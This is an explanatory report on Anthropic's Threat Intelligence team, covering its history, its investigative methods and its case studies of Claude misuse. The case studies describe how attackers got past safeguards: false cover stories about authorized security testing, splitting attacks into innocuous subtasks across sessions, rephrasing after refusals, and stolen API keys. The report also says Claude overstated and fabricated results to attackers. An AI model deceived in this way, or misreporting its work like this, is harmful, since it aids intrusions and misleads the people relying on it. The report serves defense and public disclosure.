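# Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team: how it was formed and what it does within Safeguards

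## What is Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, and how was it formed?

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates serious misuse of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. The team belongs to Safeguards, the Anthropic organization that writes the rules for using Claude, tests the models, detects misuse and enforces the rules. The team's web page, *Threat Intelligence*, lists two tasks, which are to investigate real-world cases of misuse and to work with the rest of Safeguards on better defenses. The page divides this work into six steps, from detecting suspicious activity to sharing the findings with governments, partners and the public.

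The team's name comes from computer security, where threat intelligence means gathering and analyzing information about attackers so defenders can recognize them and prepare. A threat actor is a person or group that deliberately uses a system to do harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the team's latest report, describes threat actors including suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, sellers of commercial spyware, state propaganda institutions and individuals with political motives. An indicator of compromise is a technical trace, such as an IP address or a domain name, that lets others recognize an actor's activity. If Anthropic shares one with another company, that company can search for the same actor among its own users.

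Anthropic's published Usage Policy sets out what people may and may not do with Claude. Everyday enforcement uses classifiers, which are models that each check conversations for a particular kind of policy violation. According to *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), a classifier can examine a user's request, or Claude's answer before or after delivery. The Threat Intelligence team handles a much smaller number of elaborate cases that need a human investigator.

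### Formation

Anthropic has not published when the team was founded, how many people it has or who its head reports to. Its early history therefore has to be pieced together from dated documents, most of them job advertisements. The oldest is Anthropic's *Trust and Safety Threat Investigator* (2023), which a professional association's job board copied from the company's website on 11 May 2023. Anthropic wanted one person to discover new kinds of abuse, identify malicious actors, help engineers build enforcement tools and draft the procedures for responding. The advertisement does not mention outside intelligence partners or published reports. It suggests that Anthropic expected abuse but had not yet divided up the work of dealing with it.

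By January 2025 the job had changed. Anthropic's *Threat Investigator, Trust & Safety*, a job posting that survives in a copy from 12 January, sought someone to write intelligence reports on threat actors, publish findings, maintain relationships with outside threat intelligence partners and help "build out our threat intelligence program". A month later, Anthropic's *Technical Threat Investigator* listed the same duties under a new label, Safeguards. Both postings particularly emphasized influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion.

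The words "build out" show that a program of some kind existed by January 2025, but not how new it was. Anthropic used nearly the same line in *Technical Scaled Abuse Threat Investigator*, which was on job boards in January 2026, and again that March in *Technical Cyber Threat Investigator*. By then the team had been public under its own name for months.

Anthropic published its first report on misuse of Claude on 23 April 2025, though the title is dated March 2025. In it, the company described its "intelligence program" as a safety net meant to find harms that its standard large-scale detection had missed and to add context about how bad actors were using the models. It referred to "our team" without naming it.

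Anthropic introduced the name in August 2025, when its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) credited the findings to Threat Intelligence, "a dedicated team" that investigates sophisticated misuse and works with the rest of Safeguards to improve defenses. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, used almost the same sentence and placed the team "within our Safeguards organization".

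The change from "program" in April to "team" in August may reflect a reorganization in those months, or Anthropic may just as well have given existing investigators a public name. Anthropic has not said which, so a firm founding date would be a guess.

### Jacob Klein

Jacob Klein leads the team as Head of Threat Intelligence. His speaker biographies from the RSA Conference, a security industry gathering, and the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, describe his earlier career. Before Anthropic, he was head of Trust and Safety at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, where he built the organization from scratch and ran its threat investigations, data science, operations and product policy. Earlier, he was a Strategic Threat Intelligence Manager at Google during a period that included the 2020 US election and the COVID-19 pandemic. He assessed risks for senior leadership there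 and shaped the company's approach to countering violent extremism.

Neither biography includes the date he joined Anthropic, so his career doesn't help date the team's formation. The two texts match so closely in places that they probably come from one draft, and the praise in them warrants the usual skepticism. According to the biographies, the team also red-teams Anthropic's safeguards, trying to get around them to find new weaknesses. The team's own page doesn't include this task.

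Klein also speaks publicly for the team. In August 2025 he and an investigator named Alex presented the new report in an Anthropic video, *Threat Intelligence: How Anthropic stops AI cybercrime*. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, hosts a transcript. Klein described the team's job as "finding and deeply understanding sophisticated cases of misuse" and stressed that such cases are very rare on Claude. Alex described his work as threat hunting (searching for malicious activity that automatic alerts haven't flagged), building new detections and running long investigations.

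On 20 April 2026, Klein gave a keynote titled "This Is Not a Forecast: AI-Enabled Cyber, 12 Months On" at a SANS Institute summit on AI and cybersecurity in Arlington, Virginia. "My job is to find bad actors and understand what they're doing," he told the audience, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mythos remains a mystery as security world faces rising threats* (2026).

The SANS Institute wrote in its abstract for that talk that the material covered nearly 600 banned actors over twelve months, while SiliconANGLE reported from the event that Anthropic had mapped 800 to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques. The finished study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), appeared in June and analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It counts each account as one actor, although one person can hold several, and includes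 only accounts with enough detail to analyze. Automated safeguards found some of these accounts and the team's investigations found others, so 832 is not a count of the team's cases, and neither are the two earlier figures.

### Specialists and reports

Job advertisements are the best evidence of how the team grew. In September 2025, Anthropic was still advertising a general role, *Technical Threat Investigator, Safeguards*, with the old emphasis on influence operations. At about the same time, it advertised *Technical Threat Investigator, Safeguards (CBRN)*, a role on its "threat intelligence team" for a specialist in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

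Anthropic advertised more specialist posts over the winter. In January 2026 it sought a scaled abuse investigator to pursue fraud, scams, mass account creation and distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. In March it had openings for a cyber investigator and an influence operations investigator (*Technical Influence Operations Threat Investigator*, 2026). It also advertised for a chemical and biological specialist a second time, in *Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator* (2026), where the added E stands for explosives.

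Another role supports all of these. In its *Threat Collections Engineer* job posting, Anthropic sought someone to build the systems behind investigations. These would generate leads automatically, connect to outside databases of malicious files and websites, and include data pipelines that draw on security news and material from partners. Anthropic described the team as "small", which is the closest thing to a public headcount, and wrote that collections might one day occupy several people.

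The job advertisements show that the team's work has split into specialisms, but not how many people do it. Each one proves only that there was an opening, and a repeated advertisement can mean a second position, a departure or a vacancy that nobody has filled.

The public reports have widened over the same period.

| Published | Source | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | Anthropic | Four cases: a commercial influence operation (with a longer report of its own), stolen security camera passwords, recruitment fraud, and malware by a novice |
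| August 2025 | Anthropic | Ten cases, among them data extortion, North Korean employment fraud, ransomware sales and several kinds of online fraud |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | One cyber espionage campaign |
| 3 June 2026 | Guru and colleagues | Statistics on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse |
| 10 September 2026 | Anthropic | Cases from seven harm areas: cyber and influence operations, surveillance, conventional weapons, misuse of biology, fraud (including scams) and distillation |

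The introduction to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report lists only the three 2025 reports as earlier ones. The June study appeared under the heading of the Frontier Red Team, another Anthropic group, and Verizon used some of the study's results in an annual report on data breaches. The table still includes the study because Klein co-wrote it and the Threat Intelligence team's investigations supplied part of the data.

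The September report is by far the broadest. It covers activity that the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Judging by its contents list, influence operations take up 40 pages, cyber operations 37, surveillance 30, and scams and fraud, which supplied much of the August 2025 report, only four. These page counts are a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warned that they are not typical. On 4 December 2026, the September report was still the newest threat report on *Security*, the company's list of security posts.

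### Other teams with similar names

Anthropic also uses the term "threat intelligence" in two other places on the security side of the company, including Detection & Response, the team that defends its own computer systems. In *Senior/Staff Security Engineer, Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic called itself one of the world's most interesting targets for states and advanced criminals. It wanted an engineer to track the groups most likely to attack it and search for intruders in records from its devices, cloud systems and staff accounts. Klein's investigators look at what people do with Claude. The titles are easy to confuse, and the skills overlap a good deal, since both jobs involve threat hunting, indicators of compromise and contacts with governments. OpenAI gives both kinds of work to a single Threat Intelligence team, according to its *Technical Threat Investigator*.

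The other is Global Safety, Intelligence, and Security (GSIS), which protects Anthropic's people and buildings. *Protective Intelligence Specialist* describes GSIS as the part of the security department responsible for physical risks. In June 2026, Anthropic advertised for an *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* to run its intelligence program. The work includes travel guidance, support during crises and tracking threats such as terrorism, crime, political instability and "activism".

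This corporate security work drew sharp criticism on 9 September 2026, when Daniel Boguslaw argued in the *American Prospect*, a US political magazine, that Anthropic is building an extensive system to watch activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, soon covered the article. Much of the evidence comes from a podcast in which two Anthropic security managers talked with the head of Samdesk, a company that supplies Anthropic with alerts about risks. One of the managers recalled that Samdesk had given about an hour's warning when a protest was moved earlier, which let his staff steer a visiting executive around it. Boguslaw also pointed to a GSIS job posting that listed activism among the threats to investigate, and to Anthropic's reports to police about people it considers threatening, in some cases before any crime.

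He called this "pre-crime" policing without due process, and found it hard to reconcile with Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance. The podcast passage he quoted is milder. In it, the manager spoke of moving from reactive to "proactive and predictive and preventative" work to protect high-value targets. But Anthropic also used the word "activism" in its June advertisement, so the concern about activism does not depend on the podcast. A day after the article appeared, the Threat Intelligence team published its September report, which included a chapter on people who had used Claude for surveillance, including of dissidents.

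Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, but Boguslaw quoted a July statement to the *Wall Street Journal* in which Anthropic said it follows concerning behavior over time through a "person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early.

Boguslaw wrote about corporate security staff and GSIS, and did not mention Klein or the Threat Intelligence team. The article does describe Anthropic reporting a man to the San Francisco police after he told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The man told the *San Francisco Standard* that he had been joking, and Anthropic refused to show the police his messages, citing internal policy. Safeguards looks for harmful use of Claude, so someone there may have been involved, but Boguslaw does not identify who saw the messages or who called the police. The episode is therefore no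 evidence that Klein's team took part.

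## How does the team find, investigate and stop misuse of Claude?

The team's web page lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. In practice they overlap. In its best-known case, the team banned accounts while it was still investigating what their owners had done. In another, the people it had banned came back, which gave investigators more to study.

### Where leads come from

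Anthropic lists four sources of leads: its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources, meaning material that anyone can look up.

A blocked request can lead to an investigation. In May 2026, a classifier for biological risks blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus to make it spread more easily and evade immunity. The application also placed the research at a military institute, and Anthropic found the combination worrying enough to investigate further. It found that the request came from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service.

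Classifiers look for kinds of harm already defined, while Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations") can find patterns nobody thought to look for. It groups conversations by topic, and a model writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out private information. According to *Clio* (2024), the tool can produce thousands of groups, which it arranges in a hierarchy so that an analyst can start with a broad category, such as writing assistance, and work down to narrower ones. To protect privacy, it also drops very small groups and has a model check the summaries for personal details. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside paper, is about extracting private information from such summaries despite these protections.

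Through Clio, the team found a Russian-speaking developer who was using Claude to write malware. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files for scanning, within two hours of Claude generating the code. Clio is designed to hide individuals, so there must have been a further step, but Anthropic did not explain in its August 2025 report how investigators got from a topic group to one developer's account.

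In hierarchical summarization, a model summarizes each of an account's interactions, then analyzes the summaries together for signs of misuse. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues including Klein, introduced the technique for Claude's computer use feature, which Anthropic launched in October 2024. The paper describes the work as early research.

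Hierarchical summarization is meant for misuse that looks harmless one request at a time. The September 2026 report describes an Iranian actor who split work into small tasks across several sessions. Claude refused nine out of ten of this actor's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the work was split up. Anthropic has not said that hierarchical summarization caught this actor. Anthropic wrote in April 2025 that it used both Clio and hierarchical summarization on the cases in its first report, including a commercial influence operation with more than 100 social media bot accounts, but it did not say which technique found which case.

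Investigators also compare an account's activity with typical use, looking for signs such as an unusual spike. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), they check outside material, such as industry reports and open source code, against internal records, and watch the social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums where bad actors might operate. One actor in the August 2025 report had shown members of a Russian-speaking hacking forum how to use Claude to turn stolen browser data into profiles of victims. The forum post may have been the first lead, but Anthropic did not say so.

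Other companies and researchers supply some of the best leads. Public reporting exposed some accounts belonging to North Korean workers who had fraudulently obtained remote jobs at technology companies, and private exchanges with threat intelligence partners then revealed more. About 80% of the workers' use of Claude was consistent with holding a job, and Anthropic concluded that they could not do basic technical work without AI. An independent researcher pointed the team to a Telegram bot for romance scammers with more than 10,000 monthly users. More recently, OpenAI told the team about an actor who had returned to OpenAI's platform after earlier abuse. That tip led the team to an account producing fake grassroots political posts in Kenya.

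The last method is threat hunting, in which an investigator looks for misuse without an alert or a tip. Through hunting, the team found a Chinese actor who had used Claude over nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese targets. The actor used Claude for 12 of the 14 categories of attacker behavior in MITRE ATT&CK, and appeared to have broken into major telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural management systems. The team also found a data extortion scheme that may have affected 17 or more organizations in one month. Routine detection had missed both operations. The Vietnam case suggests that hunting can be slow, although Anthropic did not say when during the nine months it found the actor.

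A wide search mostly finds people doing nothing wrong. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" for its work on biological misuse, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### From a lead to a finding

Once it has a lead, the team works out what the actor was doing and how far the activity extends. A single account is often only part of an operation. In one influence case, investigators connected about 70 apparently independent news sites to one Claude account because the sites shared a hosting setup. They traced the account to a digital advertising agency in France. In another case, the team linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers designing an autonomous drone swarm, but eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

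The team can see what people ask Claude to do, but much less of what happens afterward. Seeing the requests helps with influence operations, because the planning and writing may take place on Claude before any social media company has posts to examine. Once the posts go out, investigators depend on open-source research, public reporting and data from other companies. They rate an operation's reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One is content confined to a single community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. They rated the French agency's network only Category Two, although it published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, because most of what the team found drew little response from real people.

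Investigators also try to estimate uplift, or how much more harm an actor could do with AI than without it, by looking at speed, scale and depth. Uplift can be small even when the subject is alarming. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu viruses to mammals, but classifiers on the stronger models had limited this work to some of Anthropic's weakest models. The team judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical.

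For cyber cases, Guru and colleagues developed a risk score from 0 to 100 that adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero in any factor makes the whole score zero. That would be a poor way to rank someone who had built working malware with Claude but had no known victims. Adding the components keeps such a case visible, but it also means the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

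### Attribution

The team attempts attribution, or judging who is behind an operation, only where the evidence allows. Sometimes the people involved provide that evidence themselves. The people running three Iranian propaganda operations used foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks to hide their location, but repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institutions they worked for. Official branding in their documents and public information about the individuals supported what they said.

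People can also give Claude false information about themselves. An actor drafting plans for an anti-torpedo system posed as a US defense manufacturer, but the team assessed that the person was associated with a Chinese one. The team banned the account even though it could not identify the company. A ban depends on what someone did with Claude, so the team can act without knowing exactly who they are.

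The team says how confident it is in some of these judgments. In the September 2026 report, Anthropic linked a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to United Arab Emirates officials with high confidence. It had only low confidence that the person trying to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than part of a state body. Anthropic also warned that technical skill is now weak evidence of who is responsible, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that used to need a well-funded team.

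### The GTG-1002 investigation

The fullest published example of the team's work is the case of GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a group it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored. In mid-September 2025, the team detected an espionage campaign the group was running through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. They also used software that split the attacks into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic reported that these methods worked long enough for the campaign to get started, but that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

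The team spent the next ten days mapping the operation. The group had targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The team confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude's own record of the attacks was unreliable because Claude had frequently exaggerated its results to the operators and occasionally made them up. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work.

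Anthropic estimated that Claude had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on its own, based on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. At the peak there were thousands of requests, with several operations per second, which is faster than a person could work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

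That percentage appears to leave out the work of building the attack software. In an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein said people had built it and called that the hardest part. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI. So the estimate is better read as a measure of how much one operator could do with AI than as a sign that people had become unnecessary.

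Klein also gave CyberScoop some of the reasons for blaming China. The group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored actors, and its targets closely matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly kept office hours, from 9am to 6pm, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. The working hours are weak evidence by themselves. Klein said there was more that he could not disclose.

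During those ten days, the team banned accounts as it identified them. Investigators might have learned more about the operation by waiting, but that would have let the group keep attacking. The team also notified affected organizations when it thought this was appropriate, and it coordinated with authorities.

Investigators used Claude "extensively" to analyze the enormous amount of data. Anthropic offered this as an example of how AI can help defenders, but did not say which tasks Claude handled or how people checked the results. Those details would be useful because Claude had often misled the attackers during the same operation.

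Guru and colleagues later gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100. The group had used 30 of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk actors had used more. Its score came from how it had linked the techniques together so that Claude could carry out long stretches of an attack, which a count of techniques would not show.

### What a ban can and cannot do

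In its chapter on conventional weapons, Anthropic explained that "disrupted" meant banning every account it could link to an actor, which shut down the operation. Bans can work well when the team catches an operation early. In June 2026, for example, it banned an account being used to build a commercial surveillance platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The project was still a pilot, and the team found no evidence that its later stages had been used against real people.

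But the definition covers only the accounts the team could find. After the chikungunya case, Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that had disguised the users' location. The platform's operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform again through subscriptions under new identities, now with a system for sending biology questions to more permissive models from other developers. Anthropic had the same problem on a much larger scale with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, which it accused of copying Claude's reasoning to train its own models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

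A ban also cannot undo work that Claude has already helped with. A consultant in Mali used Claude to engineer a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, designed to monitor roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local computers with its own AI model. The ban ended the consultant's use of Claude, but Anthropic acknowledged that the system could keep operating.

Stolen API keys are a harder problem. An API key lets a customer's software use Claude, with the use billed to that customer. Criminals take keys from companies they have hacked or find them in code that someone has carelessly made public. They can sell a stolen key or use it to get computing power at the owner's expense. The key also gives them what Anthropic called "cover", because their activity appears to come from the legitimate owner.

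One French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. The actor rotated among the keys so that the malicious traffic blended in with the owners' normal use. The actor broke into at least 14 of the 42 organizations the team tracked as targets. In another case, criminals Anthropic suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

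Anthropic stressed that these keys were stolen from its customers' systems, not its own. An account under investigation may therefore belong to a victim, and banning it would punish the customer while leaving the thief free to switch to another key. The obvious remedy is to cancel the key, but the customer also has to fix the leak, or the replacement may be stolen too. Comparing a key's activity with the customer's normal use should help to detect theft, though less so when the thief takes care to imitate that use.

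In the Vietnam case, Anthropic mentioned extra monitoring and sharing intelligence with authorities, but no ban. It may still have banned the actor, since it did not mention bans in several other cases in that report either.

### Sharing what the team learns

Sharing findings matters most when Anthropic can see only part of an operation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run thousands of fake personalities on its dating apps, but used other companies' models to make profile pictures and suggest replies for its human workers. The team told the other AI companies what it had found. It also told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded their store reviews and gave them the publisher identities behind the apps. The public report describes the evasion but does not list the publishers. The team also contacts victims in some cases. In the ShinyHunters investigation, it worked with victims, the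 authorities and other companies to deal with the threat.

Anthropic publishes more technical detail about some cases than others. Security researchers criticized it for publishing no indicators of compromise for GTG-1002. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and other organizations that had information-sharing agreements with the company. The September 2026 report includes indicators for many of its cases, among them domains and IP addresses used by the dating app studio.

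Anthropic shared findings from the chikungunya investigation with government authorities and affected AI labs. It did not publicly name the institutions or countries in the biology cases. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim they meant any harm.

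## How does the team fit with the Usage Policy and its enforcement?

Most enforcement of Anthropic's rules happens without the Threat Intelligence team. Policy staff in Safeguards write the Usage Policy, and classifiers and enforcement staff apply it. Threat Intelligence's findings on serious cases help Safeguards improve the policy and its enforcement.

### Writing and applying the rules

In August 2025, Anthropic described two things that help it write the policy. The first, the Unified Harm Framework, sorts possible harms into five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. Staff use it to consider how likely a kind of misuse is and how far it could spread, but it doesn't produce a score. The second is testing with outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism, child safety and mental health. The specialists point out areas of concern, and Safeguards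 checks how Claude responds to difficult prompts in those areas. For example, during the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, to test when Claude might give outdated information. Anthropic then added a banner that sent people with voting questions to TurboVote, a voter information service.

Safeguards also advises Claude's training teams and tests each model before release. When it tested the computer use feature, it found that spammers could benefit, so Anthropic added an option to switch the feature off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

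Once a model is in use, Safeguards uses the classifiers, which are themselves Claude models, to detect violations of the Usage Policy. If a classifier detects that someone may be trying to produce spam or malware, Safeguards can automatically add instructions that steer Claude's answer away from harm. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop Claude from answering. For repeated violations, it can warn the user or close the account. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) without using too much computing power or interfering with harmless conversations.

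Automation works best when it can search for something already known. To find child sexual abuse material, Anthropic compares uploaded images with databases of known images. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between January and June 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from such matches and 2,018 from a classifier for previously unknown material. The Threat Intelligence team rarely has anything comparable to these databases, although indicators of compromise can sometimes serve a similar purpose.

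### Layers of defense

In Anthropic's video *Threat Intelligence: How Anthropic stops AI cybercrime*, Klein and Alex described the company's defenses as a series of layers:

1. Training teaches Claude to refuse harmful requests.
2. Classifiers try to detect and stop harmful activity that gets past the training.
3. Offline rules, which run separately from the conversation, look for suspicious text in prompts.
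4. Checks on new accounts look for suspicious signs at sign-up.
5. Anthropic exchanges information about known bad actors with governments and other technology companies.

Anthropic has so many layers of enforcement because it doesn't expect any one of them to be perfect. In September 2026, it gave examples of the limits of the first layer, Claude's refusals. Claude refused several requests from people building a platform to manipulate elections in Malaysia, and it recognized one of their documents as material for political defamation. They negotiated milder wording and carried on. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking propagandist wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the propagandist switched to claims from anonymous sources. Stopping someone who keeps rephrasing requests takes an account ban.

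On 22 October 2024, a North Korean group opened four accounts. The group was part of a campaign known as Contagious Interview, which uses fake job offers to trick software developers into installing malware. Automated account checks immediately banned two of the accounts, before anyone had entered a prompt. The group then abandoned the other two without using them.

There were no conversations for an investigator to read. But the group had used IP addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already reported, which is probably how the checks recognized it. If so, the automatic ban depended on other people's earlier investigations. The ban also only kept the group off Claude. According to outside research that Anthropic cited, the campaign went on to compromise more than 140 victims worldwide.

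The North Koreans who held fraudulent remote jobs were much harder to spot. In the video, the investigators estimated that only about 10% of the workers' activity looked suspicious, and that was mostly fake résumés and help with interviews. Much of the rest was ordinary programming. One worker also asked what a muffin was, and then how it differed from a cupcake. A classifier that looks for harmful requests finds very little in activity like this, so investigators also looked at the infrastructure the workers connected from.

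Klein and Alex saw another limit in the traditional security routine, in which a person reviews an automatic alert and then acts. An attacker using Claude Code may break in and steal the data before anyone understands the alert. A case is therefore more useful to Anthropic if investigators can turn it into an automatic defense.

### From cases to new defenses

A good example is the data extortion scheme that the team found through threat hunting, run by a criminal Anthropic calls GTG-2002. The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, including a cover story about authorized security testing, and then let it carry out most of the operation, including breaking into networks, sorting the stolen data and calculating how much each victim might pay. The targets included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and a church. The criminal threatened to publish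 the victims' data unless they paid, and most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

The team banned the accounts and shared technical indicators with partners. Anthropic also worked on a classifier tailored to this kind of activity and on a second detection method for its standard enforcement system. It is not clear how far along the classifier was at the time, because Anthropic wrote in the full report that it had begun developing it but in the accompanying announcement that it had already developed it.

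GTG-5004, a seller in the UK, used Claude to write ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files until they pay. The seller offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200 and labeled it as only for education and research. Claude refused many of the requests before the seller got working code. Investigators connected the forum advertisements to the activity on Claude and concluded that the seller probably couldn't have made the product without AI. Anthropic responded with new ways to detect people uploading, modifying or generating malware.

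The table shows what Anthropic reported changing after these and several other cases.

| Case | Reported | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, data extortion | August 2025 | Tailored classifier and another detection method |
| North Korean remote workers | August 2025 | Better tools for storing known indicators and matching them with activity on Claude |
| GTG-5004, ransomware sales | August 2025 | Detection of malware uploads, modification and generation |
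| Chinese campaign against Vietnamese targets | August 2025 | New detection systems for similar activity |
| GTG-1002, Chinese espionage | November 2025 | Improved cyber classifiers and prototypes of early-warning systems |
| GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group | September 2026 | Extra monitoring to find and ban related activity |
| French agency's fake news sites | September 2026 | Detection based on how the operation behaved |
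| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | September 2026 | Detection based on how the operation behaved |

The Bangladesh case shows why the newer detections look for behavior. One person had rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce false stories in support of the Awami League, a political party, using a program that always requested the same batch of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. The team expected this person to open new accounts after the ban. Those accounts would have new names and perhaps new IP addresses, but the team might still recognize the person by their use of the same program.

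Anthropic rarely publishes how well such changes work. In describing these cases, it did not say how many later attempts the new detections caught or how often they raised false alarms. In September 2026, it reported finding no malicious cyber activity on its Claude Fable and Mythos models, which have extra protections against harmful cyber work. All the cyber cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This is an indirect sign that stronger safeguards help, but the team can only report what it finds, and attackers may have had other reasons for using those models, such as cost.

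### Changes to the Usage Policy

The team's findings can also affect the rules themselves. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has changed twice since August 2025, with new versions taking effect on 15 September 2025 and 12 November 2026. The current version is the fifth since 2023, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which announced the earlier revision, addressed cybersecurity and agentic use, where Claude carries out tasks with some independence. Anthropic attributed the changes to user feedback, new products, regulation and its enforcement priorities.

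The team's work informed Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October. Anthropic wrote that the revision drew on new patterns of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance, and cited the threat report it had published four weeks earlier. The main result is a new section on deceptive campaigns, which prohibits running networks of outlets that hide their common source, building the infrastructure for such campaigns, and selling any of this as a service. The French agency's network of news sites fits the first description, and the Malaysian platform fits the other two because an Istanbul technology company was selling access to it.

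Anthropic had already banned this activity, though, under rules scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. It also wrote that most of the revision clarifies existing rules, and it did not link individual clauses to specific cases. The team's work seems to have done more to clarify the policy's coverage of these operations than to add new bans. Anthropic also loosened some political rules. Rijo found that it had dropped a ban on personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data.

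Rijo also notes that under the 2025 policy Anthropic could act if it "learned" of a violation, whereas now it can act if it "suspects" that a user may have committed one. The list of responses is longer too, with warnings and limits on use alongside throttling, suspension and termination. The new wording suits the team's work, because investigators often have to act on incomplete evidence, but it also makes it easier to act against someone who has done nothing wrong.

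### Bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes enforcement figures every six months. The figures below come from the January and July 2026 editions of its transparency page, and from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
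| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

Anthropic gave no reason for the nearly eightfold increase in bans in 2026. The latest figure works out to about 63,000 bans a day, so human investigators can have looked at only a tiny fraction. The June 2026 study of cyber misuse covered 832 banned accounts from a year.

The totals include violations of Anthropic's terms of service and bans for using Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it, so they are not a count of dangerous users either. Anthropic does not break the figures down by reason or team.

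A banned user can appeal by logging in and filling out a form, and Safeguards can then look further into the ban, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans on appeal in the second half of 2025, about 3% of the appeals it received, and 42,000 in the first half of 2026, about 11%. The higher share could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes as bans increased, or that it reviewed appeals more generously. The 42,000 reversals are less than 1% of all bans in those six months, but that isn't an error rate, because most banned users never appealed.

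### When defense looks like attack

Mistakes are especially likely in cybersecurity, a dual-use field where the same knowledge serves both attackers and defenders. Security professionals often attack their own systems to find weaknesses before criminals do, so their requests to Claude can look just like a criminal's. If Anthropic made Claude refuse everything that resembled an attack, it would also turn away many people trying to protect themselves. In the August 2025 video, the investigators mentioned people who seemed to be web developers and had found a strange file on their server. Claude identified it as malware and helped them clean up.

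Asking users about their intentions doesn't solve the problem, because a real security tester would give Claude the same explanation that the operators in the GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 cases gave. Some people also do both kinds of work. One attacker that Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the attacker also broke into and extorted.

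Under its Usage Policy, Anthropic allows people to test only systems that they own or operate, that the owner has agreed to let them test, or that are covered by an official program for reporting flaws, and they must obey the law. Claude usually can't confirm any of this from a conversation, so Anthropic's real-time safeguards may still block permitted work. In the current policy, Anthropic therefore assures users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

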